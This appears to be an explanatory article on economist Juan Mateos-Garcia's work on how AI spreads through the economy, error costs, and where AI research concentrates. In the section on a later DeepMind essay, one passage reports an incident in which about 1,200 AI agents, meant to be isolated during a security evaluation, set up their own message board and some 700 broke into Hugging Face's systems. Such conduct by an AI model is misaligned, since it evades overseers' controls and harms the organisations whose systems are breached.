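# Juan Mateos-Garcia on AI, Productivity and the Spread of AI Through the Economy

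## Who is Juan Mateos-Garcia, and what economic ideas does he build on?

Juan Mateos-Garcia is an economist who studies how artificial intelligence spreads through the economy and how it affects productivity, jobs and scientific research. He spent years at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, where he led teams that used large datasets to map new technologies. He now works at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In much of his writing, he tries to explain why AI systems have improved quickly while their economic benefits have arrived slowly, and in some firms and places far more than in others. He builds his answers on a few ideas from other economists, whom he generally credits.

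### From Sussex to Google DeepMind

Mateos-Garcia earned an economics degree at the University of Salamanca and then, according to CCCB Lab's profile *Juan Mateos García*, a master's in science and technology policy at SPRU, the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex. He worked as a researcher at SPRU and the University of Brighton before joining Nesta. His early projects had little to do with AI. *Juan Mateos-Garcia*, a profile from the creative industries research centre Creative PEC, lists a review of skills for video games and visual effects, and studies of where creative businesses cluster.

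At Nesta he was Director of Innovation Mapping in 2020 and later Director of Data Analytics. Nesta's page on him as a former employee, *Juan Mateos-Garcia*, describes a team of data engineers, data scientists, policy experts and ethicists. These biographies don't date his move to DeepMind, but it probably came between October 2022, when he attended a conference after which he wrote about Nesta projects, and November 2024, when he co-signed a DeepMind essay. His latest dated job title comes from a Kellogg School of Management seminar notice, *AI in Science* (2025), which calls him an "impact data analyst" who tracks the adoption and effects of AI "for strategy, communications, and policy". He does this job for a company that sells AI, which is relevant when reading his recent work. He was still there in July 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) thanked him among the in-house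 experts who had helped with it.

His main writings on AI and the measurement of innovation, in order:

- 2017, alone: *To Err is Algorithm*, a formal model of the mistakes algorithms make and the human supervision needed to catch them.
- 2018, with Joel Klinger and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos: *Deep learning, deep change?*, which maps the development of AI as a general purpose technology.
- Around the start of 2019, alone: *The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Nesta, on why AI makes the economy harder to manage.
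- 2020, alone: *The Economics of AI Today*, in The Gradient, a review of research that economists had presented at a conference in Toronto.
- About 2022, with George Richardson: a discussion paper that sorts British companies into industries by the text of their own descriptions.
- 2024, with Conor Griffin, Don Wallace, Hanna Schieve and Pushmeet Kohli: *A new golden age of discovery*, the DeepMind essay on AI in science.

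He and his Nesta colleagues published other mapping studies in the same years.

### Productivity, and two ways to keep it growing

Labour productivity is the amount an economy produces per hour of work. A useful invention normally raises its level once. Suppose a new machine makes every worker 10 percent more productive and firms take ten years to install it. Productivity grows by about one extra percentage point a year for those ten years. Growth then falls back to its old rate, but productivity stays 10 percent higher than it would have been without the machine.

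Baily, Byrne and colleagues write in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) that two kinds of innovation can do better than this. One is the general purpose technology, of which electricity is the usual example. A technology qualifies only if many industries adopt it, their use of it leads to further innovations (including new products and new ways of organising work), and the core technology keeps improving, which sets off the next round of adoption and innovation.

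Economists had a particular reason to suspect that AI belongs in this class. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe AI systems as "prediction machines", which make predictions cheap and abundant. Amazon's recommendation engine, for instance, predicts what each visitor might want to buy. As Mateos-Garcia points out in The Gradient, almost every industry from farming to finance has prediction problems, so cheap prediction could be useful nearly everywhere.

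Baily and colleagues apply the three tests to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The evidence is strongest for continual improvement. In 2007 a $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 teraflops, or trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 chip delivered 15.1, so the price per teraflop fell from about $1,160 to about $20. The cost of training a model of a given size also halved roughly every eight months through 2024. As examples of knock-on innovation, they cite coding assistants, AI agents and ChatGPT, which lets people converse with models they had earlier used mainly through code. Many of these examples are software built by software firms, so they are weaker evidence of change in the rest of the economy. Baily and colleagues call the case "suggestive".

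The other kind of innovation is the invention of a method of invention: a new tool that makes research itself more productive. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern proposed at the first Toronto conference on the economics of AI, in 2017, that AI is one of these as well as a general purpose technology. A crude formula shows why the distinction matters:

growth in useful knowledge = research productivity × research effort

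If a tool doubles research productivity, the same scientists add twice as much knowledge every year, and they go on doing so after every laboratory has the tool. It is the growth rate that rises. (This assumes that new ideas do not get harder to find at the same pace, which would eat up the gain.)

In a model that Mateos-Garcia summarises, Agrawal and colleagues show how such a tool might help with biomedical and materials research, much of which they treat as a search for needles in haystacks. Testing each of the millions of candidate molecules or protein structures is expensive, but an AI system can rank them so that researchers waste fewer tests. The gain depends on training data and on teams that know both AI and the scientific field. Mateos-Garcia adds that one could see the "Singularity", or runaway machine intelligence, as the extreme case, in which AI systems that create better ideas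 get better at creating AI systems. From their early study of computer science papers, he and his colleagues drew the much more modest conclusion that AI was at least an invention in the methods of computing.

### Diffusion and complementary investment

Even a good technology adds little to national productivity until people use it. Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion, which covers both how many firms adopt it and how deeply each one uses it. The two can differ a good deal. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 50 percent of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary even more. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the gap to who answered,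 because the Census sample represents all American firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations.

Most new technology is useless to a firm without complementary investment in skills, data, infrastructure and reorganisation. Many of these assets are intangible. A firm can buy a server, but it has to learn through its own costly trial and error which decisions to hand to an algorithm and how to organise its staff's work around it. Mateos-Garcia's example is again Amazon. It built data systems and computing infrastructure to go with its AI, and over the years it also developed habits that a competitor cannot buy, such as an obsession with the customer and open connections between its own information systems and those of its sellers.

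In a 2018 paper that Mateos-Garcia relies on, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this to explain why advances in AI were taking so long to show up in productivity figures. A firm with 100 employees might take ten of them off their normal work for two years to clean up its data and redesign its procedures. It pays the same wages and sells about a tenth less, so its measured productivity falls by about a tenth. The improved data and procedures are valuable, but they mostly aren't counted in output figures. The benefit appears later, when the new procedures start to raise output. If thousands of firms do this at once, a whole economy can look stagnant during a technological boom. Economists call the dip and later rise a productivity J-curve.

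An obvious weakness of the theory is that intangible assets are hard to observe, so a believer can always say that the gains are on their way. At the Toronto conference in 2019, Daniel Rock offered some indirect evidence. When Google released TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building machine learning systems, the market value of firms that already employed AI talent went up. Mateos-Garcia reports one interpretation, that investors thought those firms had the hidden assets to make use of the toolkit. That is reasonable, but share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about when the profits will come, or whether they will come at all. Rock also found that the link between engineering skills and a firm's value faded once he controlled for unobserved features of each firm. Those features might be AI-related intangibles or simply good management.

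### The task-based model, with Amazon as the example

For AI's effect on jobs, Mateos-Garcia uses a framework that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from earlier work by Joseph Zeira. They treat the economy as a big collection of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. A new AI system changes the division, and its effect on the demand for labour runs through four channels. Mateos-Garcia illustrates the first two with Amazon:

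- Displacement: the AI system takes over tasks that people used to do. Amazon laid off its book reviewers when it adopted its automatic recommender, although some later came back. Demand for labour falls.
- Augmentation: the system makes other people's tasks more valuable. Once the recommender can match each visitor with an obscure title, every dollar that Amazon spends on its website or on stocking more books earns a bigger return, so it generally wants more of the workers who do those things.
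- Capital deepening: AI systems add to the stock of equipment that workers use, which makes them more productive and raises the demand for them.
- Reinstatement: AI creates tasks that did not exist before, such as developing machine learning systems or labelling the data that train them.

Together, the four effects can raise or lower the demand for labour. The model therefore differs from forecasts of a jobs apocalypse, which are based only on displacement, and from the older assumption in economics that new technology always ends up raising the demand for labour.

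The new tasks may not suit the people who lost the old ones. David Autor and Anna Salomons tracked new job titles in US Census records since the 1950s. Most new titles once came from middle-income occupations, but more recently most have come from highly skilled technical work or from less skilled personal services, such as personal training. A displaced clerk may not be able to do the technical work and may not want the service work.

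In the model, Mateos-Garcia calls AI "mediocre" if it is good enough to replace workers but not good enough to increase the demand for labour through the other channels. (Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".) Mediocre AI could harm workers more than better AI would. In an invented example, a firm employs 100 people at $100 a day each, and an AI system can do the work of ten of them. If the system costs $950 a day, the firm saves $50, or half a percent of its wage bill, so it buys the system. Suppose it passes the saving on in lower prices and its sales rise in proportion. Sales then grow by half a percent, and the firm ends up with about 90 employees. If the system costs only $100 a day, the firm saves 9 percent, sales grow by about 10 percent, and it needs about 99 employees to do the remaining tasks. Both systems displace the same amount of labour, but only the cheaper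 one creates enough new business to make up for most of it. Output per employee rises by a ninth in both cases, so that figure doesn't show which system the firm bought.

The effect on the whole economy depends on where the ten workers go. Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik, whose model Mateos-Garcia also discusses, show that AI can indirectly lower productivity if displaced workers end up in low-productivity jobs. If each worker in the example finds work that produces $80 a day, the economy spends $950 a day on computers, electricity and engineers to free up people who produce $800 elsewhere. That leaves the economy $150 a day worse off, even though the decision made financial sense for the firm. With the $100 system, it would be $700 a day better off.

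Mateos-Garcia takes the basic channels from Acemoglu and Restrepo and adds reasons why AI might turn out mediocre. He complained in 2020 that the large-scale models were built on the assumption that AI would raise productivity as long as firms made the right complementary investments, and that they largely left out error, bias, manipulation and workers who ignore what the system recommends. Even an accurate system yields a mediocre return if people disregard its advice. In a study from the conference, Michael Luca and colleagues found that an algorithm was better than human inspectors at choosing which Boston restaurants to inspect, but the inspectors often failed to follow it.

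Mateos-Garcia's 2017 model covers the cost of errors, and of catching them, too. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100 and each correct decision is worth a dollar. If a mistake costs $10, as a bad film recommendation might at most, the firm earns $89 per hundred decisions. If a mistake costs $1,000, it loses $901 and has to pay people to check the decisions. He gives three reasons why this limits how far organisations should automate: further gains in accuracy get harder to achieve, people have more incentive to game an algorithm as it becomes popular, and human supervision gets more expensive. Baily and colleagues note that generative AI has since matched human performance on many benchmarks. Fewer systems will therefore be mediocre because they lack ability, but a capable system can still be a mediocre investment if it needs expensive checking or if nobody acts on its output.

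### An economist who measures

Mateos-Garcia reviews theory and has built at least one formal model, but he has spent most of his career on measurement. In his account of the October 2022 conference for the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, he describes economics as in many ways a race "between economic change and our ability to measure it". Official statistics sort firms into industry categories that change slowly, so a new industry can grow for years before it has its own category. His paper with Richardson avoids this problem by grouping companies that describe themselves in similar ways, which produces hundreds of sectors. In other work he uses research papers as data, and Nesta also collected online job advertisements. He concedes that such data are often unrepresentative and hard to compare over time, and he wants them to supplement official statistics.

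He also wants to measure both the direction and the speed of a technology's development. In the same piece, he writes that engineers could have developed electric cars in the early twentieth century but concentrated on combustion engines, and that a government could not tell from a count of patents which path they were on. Science policy research, the field he trained in, has similar concerns. His interest in direction is also why he objected, in The Gradient, to economists modelling AI as a shock from outside the economy. He proposed that they study AI progress as a form of production, with data, software, computing power and skilled labour as inputs.

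At DeepMind, Mateos-Garcia's focus has moved towards who uses AI and with what effect. In December 2024 he praised Clio on Bluesky as a source of evidence about how people really adopt AI. Clio is a system that the AI company Anthropic uses to group and chart its users' conversations. He does not appear to have published a headline forecast of what AI will add to GDP. In January 2025 he mentioned Acemoglu's paper on the macroeconomics of AI while recommending a podcast whose hosts had not been much impressed by it, but he gave no estimate of his own.

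## Why does he expect AI's economic effects to be slow and uneven?

Economists who debated AI in the late 2010s mostly argued about how soon it would raise productivity and how many jobs it would eliminate. Mateos-Garcia thought nearly all of them assumed that the systems would work, and he questioned this assumption in *The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. In the Nesta blog post that summarises the essay, he reviews the algorithmic controversies of 2018, including failures in social media, criminal justice and self-driving cars.

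He defines AI systems as "socio-technical systems" that inform or automate behaviour in changing conditions. This definition includes the people and procedures around the software, so a system can fail even if its software is excellent. He also describes how an AI system depends on other investments within an organisation, how organisations depend on each other's honesty, and how social groups depend on each other's choices. Later generations inherit today's decisions, which creates a risk of lock-in.

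### Uncertain returns inside organisations

A firm that buys an AI system doesn't know in advance what it will get. It has to make complementary investments, and it needs people to watch for errors, because a system that works today may fail when conditions change. Since managers have to guess at all of this, optimistic ones invest too much and are surprised by failures, while pessimistic ones pass up good uses. Mateos-Garcia expected the same split between industries, with bubbles in technology and advertising while health care and government lagged.

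Firms can learn by experimenting, but their experiments also help competitors. Suppose a retailer pays for ten trials and nine fail. Its rivals can copy the one that worked and skip the other nine. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for others to go first. Firms that go first have a reason to keep their results secret, or to hoard the data, computing power and staff that imitators would need. Such secrecy and hoarding widen the gap between leaders and followers.

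This is in some tension with his view that the know-how behind a company like Amazon is very hard to copy, which should make free-riding less of a problem. Both views are probably partly right, since other companies can easily find out that something works but still struggle to do it themselves.

His remedy is to pay for experiments and publish the results. Nesta had already run funds that set up digital projects as trials and evaluated them, and he suggested an independent "Artificial Intelligence Growth Lab" to test what different algorithms do for organisations. He most wanted such experiments where AI could do a lot of public good but had no obvious business model.

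### What a mistake costs

Mateos-Garcia complains in The Gradient that economists leave out AI's failures or hide them in the "black box" of intangible investment. This matters for forecasting because some of the costs of failure grow with use and can make a system permanently uneconomic, whereas a start-up cost goes away once firms have spent enough.

His 2017 model shows how. Mateos-Garcia describes an algorithm by its accuracy *a*, the reward *r* for a right decision and the penalty *p* for a wrong one. The expected value of each decision is:

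*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *p*

This is positive only when *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds of being right, is larger than *p*/*r*, the ratio of penalty to reward.

In an invented example, an organisation makes 1,000 decisions a day with a system that is right 95 percent of the time, and each right decision is worth £1. The odds are 19 to 1, so the system pays as long as an error costs less than £19. The organisation can also hire reviewers for £400 a day, who catch 90 percent of the errors. Its daily result is then:

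| | Without reviewers | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each error costs £5 | £700 gain | £525 gain |
| Each error costs £50 | £1,550 loss | £300 gain |

The right decisions bring in £950 every day. Without reviewers, the 50 errors cost either £250 or £2,500. With reviewers, only five errors get through. (The table counts a corrected decision as worth nothing. His formula gives it the £1 reward too, which would add £45 to each figure in the last column.)

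The top row roughly describes an advertising company, and the bottom row a hospital. The advertiser can use the system without hiring anyone. The hospital has to recruit reviewers first, and if they cost more than £700 a day, it should not use the system. To do without reviewers, it would need an algorithm that is right just over 98 percent of the time. So advertising adopts first, even though both have the same software with the same accuracy.

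Mateos-Garcia suspected that an algorithm eventually becomes less accurate as its use expands to stranger cases. If the hospital adds another 1,000 decisions a day and only 90 percent are accurate, the correct ones earn £900, but ten missed errors cost £500 and the reviewers cost another £400, leaving no gain. Reviewers have to check decisions one by one, even though a data scientist can improve millions at once. He pointed to Facebook, which in 2017 was hiring 3,000 people to moderate content, equal to almost a fifth of its workforce.

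Advertising is also less safe than it appears in the top row. YouTube learned how much its errors cost only when brands noticed their adverts next to hate videos. An industry that underestimates *p* will adopt too much AI too early.

The model has a gap in health care. It starts from an online video company with far too many decisions for people to make, whereas in a hospital people already make the decisions and sometimes get them wrong. Mateos-Garcia acknowledges that humans err, but leaves this as an extension of the model. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarises a Swedish trial that shows why it matters. Jessie Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. Ordinary screening caught 73.8 percent of cancers and AI-supported screening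 caught 80.5 percent, with no more false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. Because AI reduced both errors and checking, the trial is a counterexample to the idea that high stakes always mean expensive supervision, although it comes from one country with experienced radiologists. Establishing the result also took a trial of more than 100,000 people, which an advertiser would not need before trying a new algorithm.

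### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

In AI markets, the seller usually knows more than the buyer. Mateos-Garcia gives examples of scientists who exaggerate their results to funders, and companies that use brittle systems in unsuitable settings or exploit their users' data. A customer may not know whether an algorithm or a hidden human worker is producing the output.

Another invented example shows how this can stop good products from spreading. A hospital is choosing between two scheduling systems, one worth £100,000 to it and one worth £20,000, and it can't tell which is which. It will pay at most the average, £60,000. If the better system costs £80,000 to make, its maker leaves the market and the hospital can buy only the worse one. George Akerlof used the same reasoning in 1970 to explain why sellers of good used cars struggle to get a fair price.

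Mateos-Garcia thought firms might compete by cutting corners on safety, or buyers might abandon AI in some markets after a catastrophe. Others might develop AI in-house because they trusted nobody else's. This is realistic mainly for large companies, so it would add to concentration.

He doubted that voluntary ethics codes would be enough. He wanted legal requirements for transparency and rules about which systems firms may deploy and with what safeguards. Regulators would run experiments to find out where firms can safely innovate without permission, to avoid stifling new ideas.

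This remedy has a drawback that he reported himself a year or so later. Suk Lee and colleagues asked businesses how different kinds of AI regulation would change their plans. General rules created more barriers to adoption than rules for a particular sector, and small firms faced the biggest barriers. Regulation could therefore build trust while slowing diffusion, and it might favour the large companies he was worried about.

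### The automator's dilemma

The first two problems mostly lead to too little adoption or bad adoption, but Mateos-Garcia uses the automator's dilemma to describe how a society can end up with too much. People choose a cheap ride or a quick delivery, and some of the harm falls on others, such as a driver with a less secure job or a warehouse worker under tighter monitoring. Voters who want cheaper public services may similarly harm the vulnerable people who rely on them.

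Suppose 100 people can each save £5 by choosing an automated service, and each choice does £8 of harm, spread evenly over all 100. One person who switches saves £5 and bears only 8p of the harm, so switching makes sense. When everyone switches, each person saves £5 and bears £8. They are all £3 worse off, and still nobody gains by switching back alone. (The numbers are invented.)

The danger to productivity comes later, if people decide that AI benefits only a few and turn against it. Mateos-Garcia proposes what he calls solidarity, in which governments and civil society groups would ask the public what it wants from AI and write the answers into research programmes and regulation. They would also support those who lose out, perhaps with retraining, a share in the ownership of AI capital or a basic income. He doesn't say which he prefers and treats the choice as a question for research. This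 remedy is less developed than shared experiments or transparency rules. Public consultation can reveal that people want less automation, but it doesn't stop each of them from taking the cheap ride, so limiting automation would depend mostly on the regulation.

### "Think Internet, not Skynet"

By 2020 he had condensed this into a slogan contrasting Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, with ARPANET, the internet's ancestor. ARPANET took almost a decade to start connecting up and far longer to have much economic effect. Mateos-Garcia expected AI to follow a similar path. Some firms would try it and fail, others would learn from them, and skills shortages, regulation and consumer fears would hold back some uses and favour others.

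Forecasters therefore can't infer economic output directly from what AI can do. In a 2025 projection for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Alexander Arnon estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of US GDP. He assumes that only 23 percent of the affected tasks are worth automating, which leaves about 9 percent of GDP. AI then saves about a quarter of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is only part of their total cost, so the saving comes to less than 2 percent of GDP, and adoption takes years. Even after allowing for better technology, he projects an economy only 1.5 percent larger by 2035. His savings estimate is probably too low, because it relies on studies of tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, but the same steps would apply with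 better numbers.

Other forecasters' estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). They disagree partly about AI's capabilities and partly about the obstacles to adoption that worried Mateos-Garcia. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year and the OECD barely 0.5, largely because the OECD's economists think regulation, liability and inertia will hold adoption back.

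A more direct test comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists to forecast growth under several scenarios for AI capability. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, disagreement about what those capabilities would do to the economy explained about 50 times as much of the variation in forecasts for 2030 as disagreement about the capabilities themselves. That fits Mateos-Garcia's argument well, but the larger share was still only about 16 percent of the variation, and the economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before much of the progress in AI in 2026.

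### What the data show so far

There is strong evidence that AI is spreading unevenly. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in seven countries and found that 43 percent of Americans used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, against 36 percent in the UK and 26 percent in Italy. Among European firms, adoption has more than doubled since 2023, and the countries that led early have tended to pull further ahead. Management makes a large difference. Workers in better-managed firms use AI more, and the gap between the US and Europe almost disappears once Bick and colleagues account for whether employers encourage its use. American and European workers can buy the same chatbots, so the gap looks much more like a difference between organisations than between technologies.

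The claim that the effects will be slow is harder to judge, because AI use has spread quickly but measured benefits have not. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, in a study that Imas reviews, and found that about 70 percent of firms were using AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

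Studies with better measurement do find gains. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues compared over 12,000 European firms and estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average, with larger gains in firms that spent more on training, software and data. At the industry level, Bick and colleagues found that an extra 10 percentage points of AI adoption went with 2 to 5 points of additional productivity growth in Europe over periods ending in 2024. They found no such link for 2015 to 2019, so these industries weren't simply the ones that always grow faster. The result for the US was similar. They stress that this doesn't prove AI caused the growth, and a thriving industry may just have more money to spend on AI. They also found no clear link between adoption and employment, so the feared job losses from automation hadn't shown up at the industry level.

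Experts still disagree about whether AI is raising productivity across the US economy. Productivity grew by 2.8 percent over the year to the end of 2025, and the economist Jason Furman, previously a sceptic, now thinks AI may be contributing. Money and Banking attributes AI's visible effect so far mainly to spending on data centres and chips, and points out that productivity picked up before that boom began. The new equipment therefore can't have started the pickup, though office workers already using chatbots on other companies' servers could have.

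### Do general models spread faster?

Mateos-Garcia developed these arguments before ChatGPT. The systems he had in mind needed large labelled datasets, and he warned that software from one industry might be little use in another. A general model removes much of that difficulty. A law firm and a machine shop can both subscribe to the same one and start using it that day, asking for help in plain English. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, might also do part of the adoption work, such as compliance paperwork. If so, the slow spread of electricity or the early internet is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

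Usage figures partly support this objection. Arnon finds that generative AI was reaching workers somewhat faster than personal computers, the internet or cloud computing did. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. The amount of text it generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew fourfold among firms that were already customers by June 2025, so existing customers were also using it more.

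But text is an input to a firm's work, and seven times as much of it need not be worth seven times as much. Somebody has to read it, check it and act on it. Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast and still waits for colleagues to review it. The American public companies in the study by Chatterji and colleagues also fit the older theory. Those that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger than the others and spent more heavily on research and organisation, so many had probably made part of the complementary investment already. (The study comes from OpenAI, and some of the "non-adopters" may use a competitor's product.)

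The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against expecting slow adoption than against expecting slow returns. General models have made it easy to start using AI, but firms still have to check its output and reorganise their work. More reliable models should reduce the amount of checking.

### Another explanation from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, three of Mateos-Garcia's colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a different account of why such capable AI had changed the economy so little. The economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, published it as the essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026) and set out the mathematics in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). They present the account as their own view rather than the company's.

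They separate two abilities. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and coordination is the ability to work well with others. In their main example, a firm's output per worker rises in proportion to its competence, but its best size depends only on the average coordination score *c* of its members:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

At a score of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no upper limit, because a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Doubling everyone's competence would double output per worker but leave the best size unchanged. Imas and colleagues think AI has so far improved mostly in competence. They cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, partly because the agents lost information when passing work along. Those systems are now old, but Imas and colleagues think agents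 still coordinate fairly poorly.

Mateos-Garcia attributes the delay to human organisations having to learn how to use AI, while Imas, Koh and Legg attribute much of it to the AI itself. Their forecast is therefore very different: if agents learn to coordinate, a new firm made up entirely of AI agents could undercut existing firms that never learned to use AI. In one version of their example, AI coordination gradually rises to about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once. Imas expects wages to change before employment does. When AI only matches the average person in the model, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 units.

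The authors call these scenarios, not forecasts, and admit that the formula is a little ad hoc. The example also leaves out most of what Mateos-Garcia cared about, because it assumes that buyers know what they are getting and that the loss from a mistake is never greater than the output it spoils. Yet the authors describe an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, supposedly isolated from each other during a security evaluation, set up their own message board, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They treat it as a breakdown of organisation, though one could equally say that the agents coordinated rather well on something nobody wanted. In Mateos-Garcia's model, such an incident means a very large *p*, and a firm run by such agents would have to pay for a great deal of checking.

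## What did his data show about where AI research concentrates?

Mateos-Garcia's worry that leading companies would hoard data, computing power and skilled staff came mostly from economic theory. To look for evidence, he and his colleagues at Nesta downloaded more than a million research papers, used software to identify each paper's topic and where its authors worked, and checked which places and organisations stood out.

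The studies Mateos-Garcia co-wrote bear on three claims that people often confuse: that AI research has become narrower, that the narrowing does harm, and that a few companies or places capture the gains from AI. The evidence for each is quite different. Joel Klinger was first author of the two studies on the geography and the narrowing of AI research, and Roman Jurowetzki was first author of the one on researchers who move to industry.

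### Three tests for deep learning

Deep learning trains layered networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in large datasets, and today's language models are built on it. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) asked whether deep learning was developing like a general purpose technology. They started with 1.3 million papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, often before peer review, and kept about 134,000 on computer science and machine learning. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 28 topics, two of which contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". They counted a paper as deep learning if it scored high enough on either of those two topics. About 15,000 papers, or 11 percent, met that threshold.

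They then applied three tests:

- Growth: deep learning went from 3 percent of the papers before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards.
- Spread: its share rose in nearly all of the 35 largest computer science subjects, most visibly in those that work with images and other unstructured data.
- Impact: in most subjects, deep learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter than of all papers. They averaged 6.2 citations a year, against 2.5 for the rest.

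Deep learning passed all three tests, but they are weaker than they sound. The subjects in the spread test are nearly all branches of computing, so passing it is little evidence that deep learning has spread to farming or finance. A citation shows that another researcher noticed a paper, but businesses may never have heard of it. Someone who counted electrical engineering articles in 1900 would have learned little about how many factories had electric motors. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume research tracks business use.

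Patents are a little closer to products. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) looked for similar features in US patents from 1990 to 2019, using four methods to identify AI patents. All four sets of patents showed the features to some extent. But only 1.36 percent of the patents identified by at least one method were identified by all four, and growth in recent years slowed in two of the sets while it sped up in the other two. The finding that AI patents have these features is therefore fairly robust, but their measured growth rate depends heavily on what counts as AI.

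### Which countries and regions led?

To compare places of different sizes, Klinger and colleagues used an index of specialisation:

specialisation = deep learning's share of a place's papers ÷ deep learning's share of all papers

If 22 percent of a region's papers are about deep learning and the world figure is 11 percent, the region scores 2. The United States produced about a third of deep learning papers, but also about a third of other papers, so it was not especially specialised in deep learning. China had the highest score of the large countries, and its score had changed little since before 2012. Singapore and South Korea rose quickly. Of the European countries with the most papers, only the UK and France did not decline. Among regions, Oxfordshire's score rose more than sevenfold.

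Klinger and colleagues expected the geography of deep learning research to change as the early car industry's did, when newcomers could enter while nobody knew which design would win, and a few centres later pulled ahead. The top ten countries' share of highly cited deep learning papers did fall around 2012 and then recover, so they suggested that the opportunity for new entrants might be ending. But computer science as a whole showed a similar dip, so part of the pattern may only reflect who was starting to use arXiv.

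To measure local industry, they used Crunchbase, a commercial directory that listed 257,000 technology companies and other organisations. They trained a model to guess a company's sector from its description, then ran it on the abstracts of research papers. If it often labelled deep learning papers "data analytics", data analytics counted as a related industry. Across 451 regions, related research on its own had no clear link with later specialisation in deep learning. Regions with both related research and related companies did better. A plausible reason is that developers and customers share knowledge more easily when they are near each other.

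This is a correlation, and the model explains only about a sixth of the differences between regions. Chinese regions were far more specialised than it predicts. Klinger and colleagues suggest access to data and supportive policies as reasons. Gaps in Crunchbase may also contribute. Chinese provinces were much less visible there than in the research papers, so the apparent effect of being in China could come partly from companies missing from the directory. In their 2019 revision, Klinger and colleagues say they left out papers by researchers at multinational corporations because they could not tie those authors to one location. The regional map therefore omits much of the work of companies like Google and Microsoft.

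### Did AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos examined what researchers were neglecting. They sorted roughly 100,000 AI papers into more than 500 topics and measured diversity in three ways. An invented field with three topics shows how the measures differ. In it, image recognition and speech recognition often appear in the same papers, so the distance between them is only 0.2, while logic is 0.9 away from both.

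| Share of image, speech and logic | Concentration | Rao-Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Concentration is the sum of the squared shares, so a higher number means less diversity. It is the same in the last two rows. The Rao-Stirling index differs between them because it multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. A third measure, Weitzman's, uses only the distances. It is the same in every row because all three topics are present in all of them.

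On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from about 2017. Weitzman's measure mostly levelled off earlier. The plateau remained when the analysis used a different topic algorithm, a broader definition of AI, or a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year, though diversity fell slightly in some of these checks.

The diversity of AI research plateaued, so "narrowing" is a strong word for it. In a later essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger write that diversity had "even started to decline", while the original paper says only that it had perhaps started to. The measures are also relative. If a topic goes from 2 percent of 10,000 papers to 1.5 percent of 30,000, its share falls while its output rises from 200 papers to 450. This matters because 60 percent of the field's papers appeared after 2018.

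Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists about 118,000 papers on computer vision in 2024, compared with 17,500 on evolutionary computation and 11,500 on logic and reasoning. It also describes the range of topics as still expanding. Its categories are much coarser than the 500 topics, so these more recent counts can't show whether the plateau turned into a decline.

### How companies differed from universities

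Companies accounted for about 10 percent of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other fields on arXiv. To compare them fairly with everyone else, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. They more often covered recommendation systems, advertising and graphics chips, while academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

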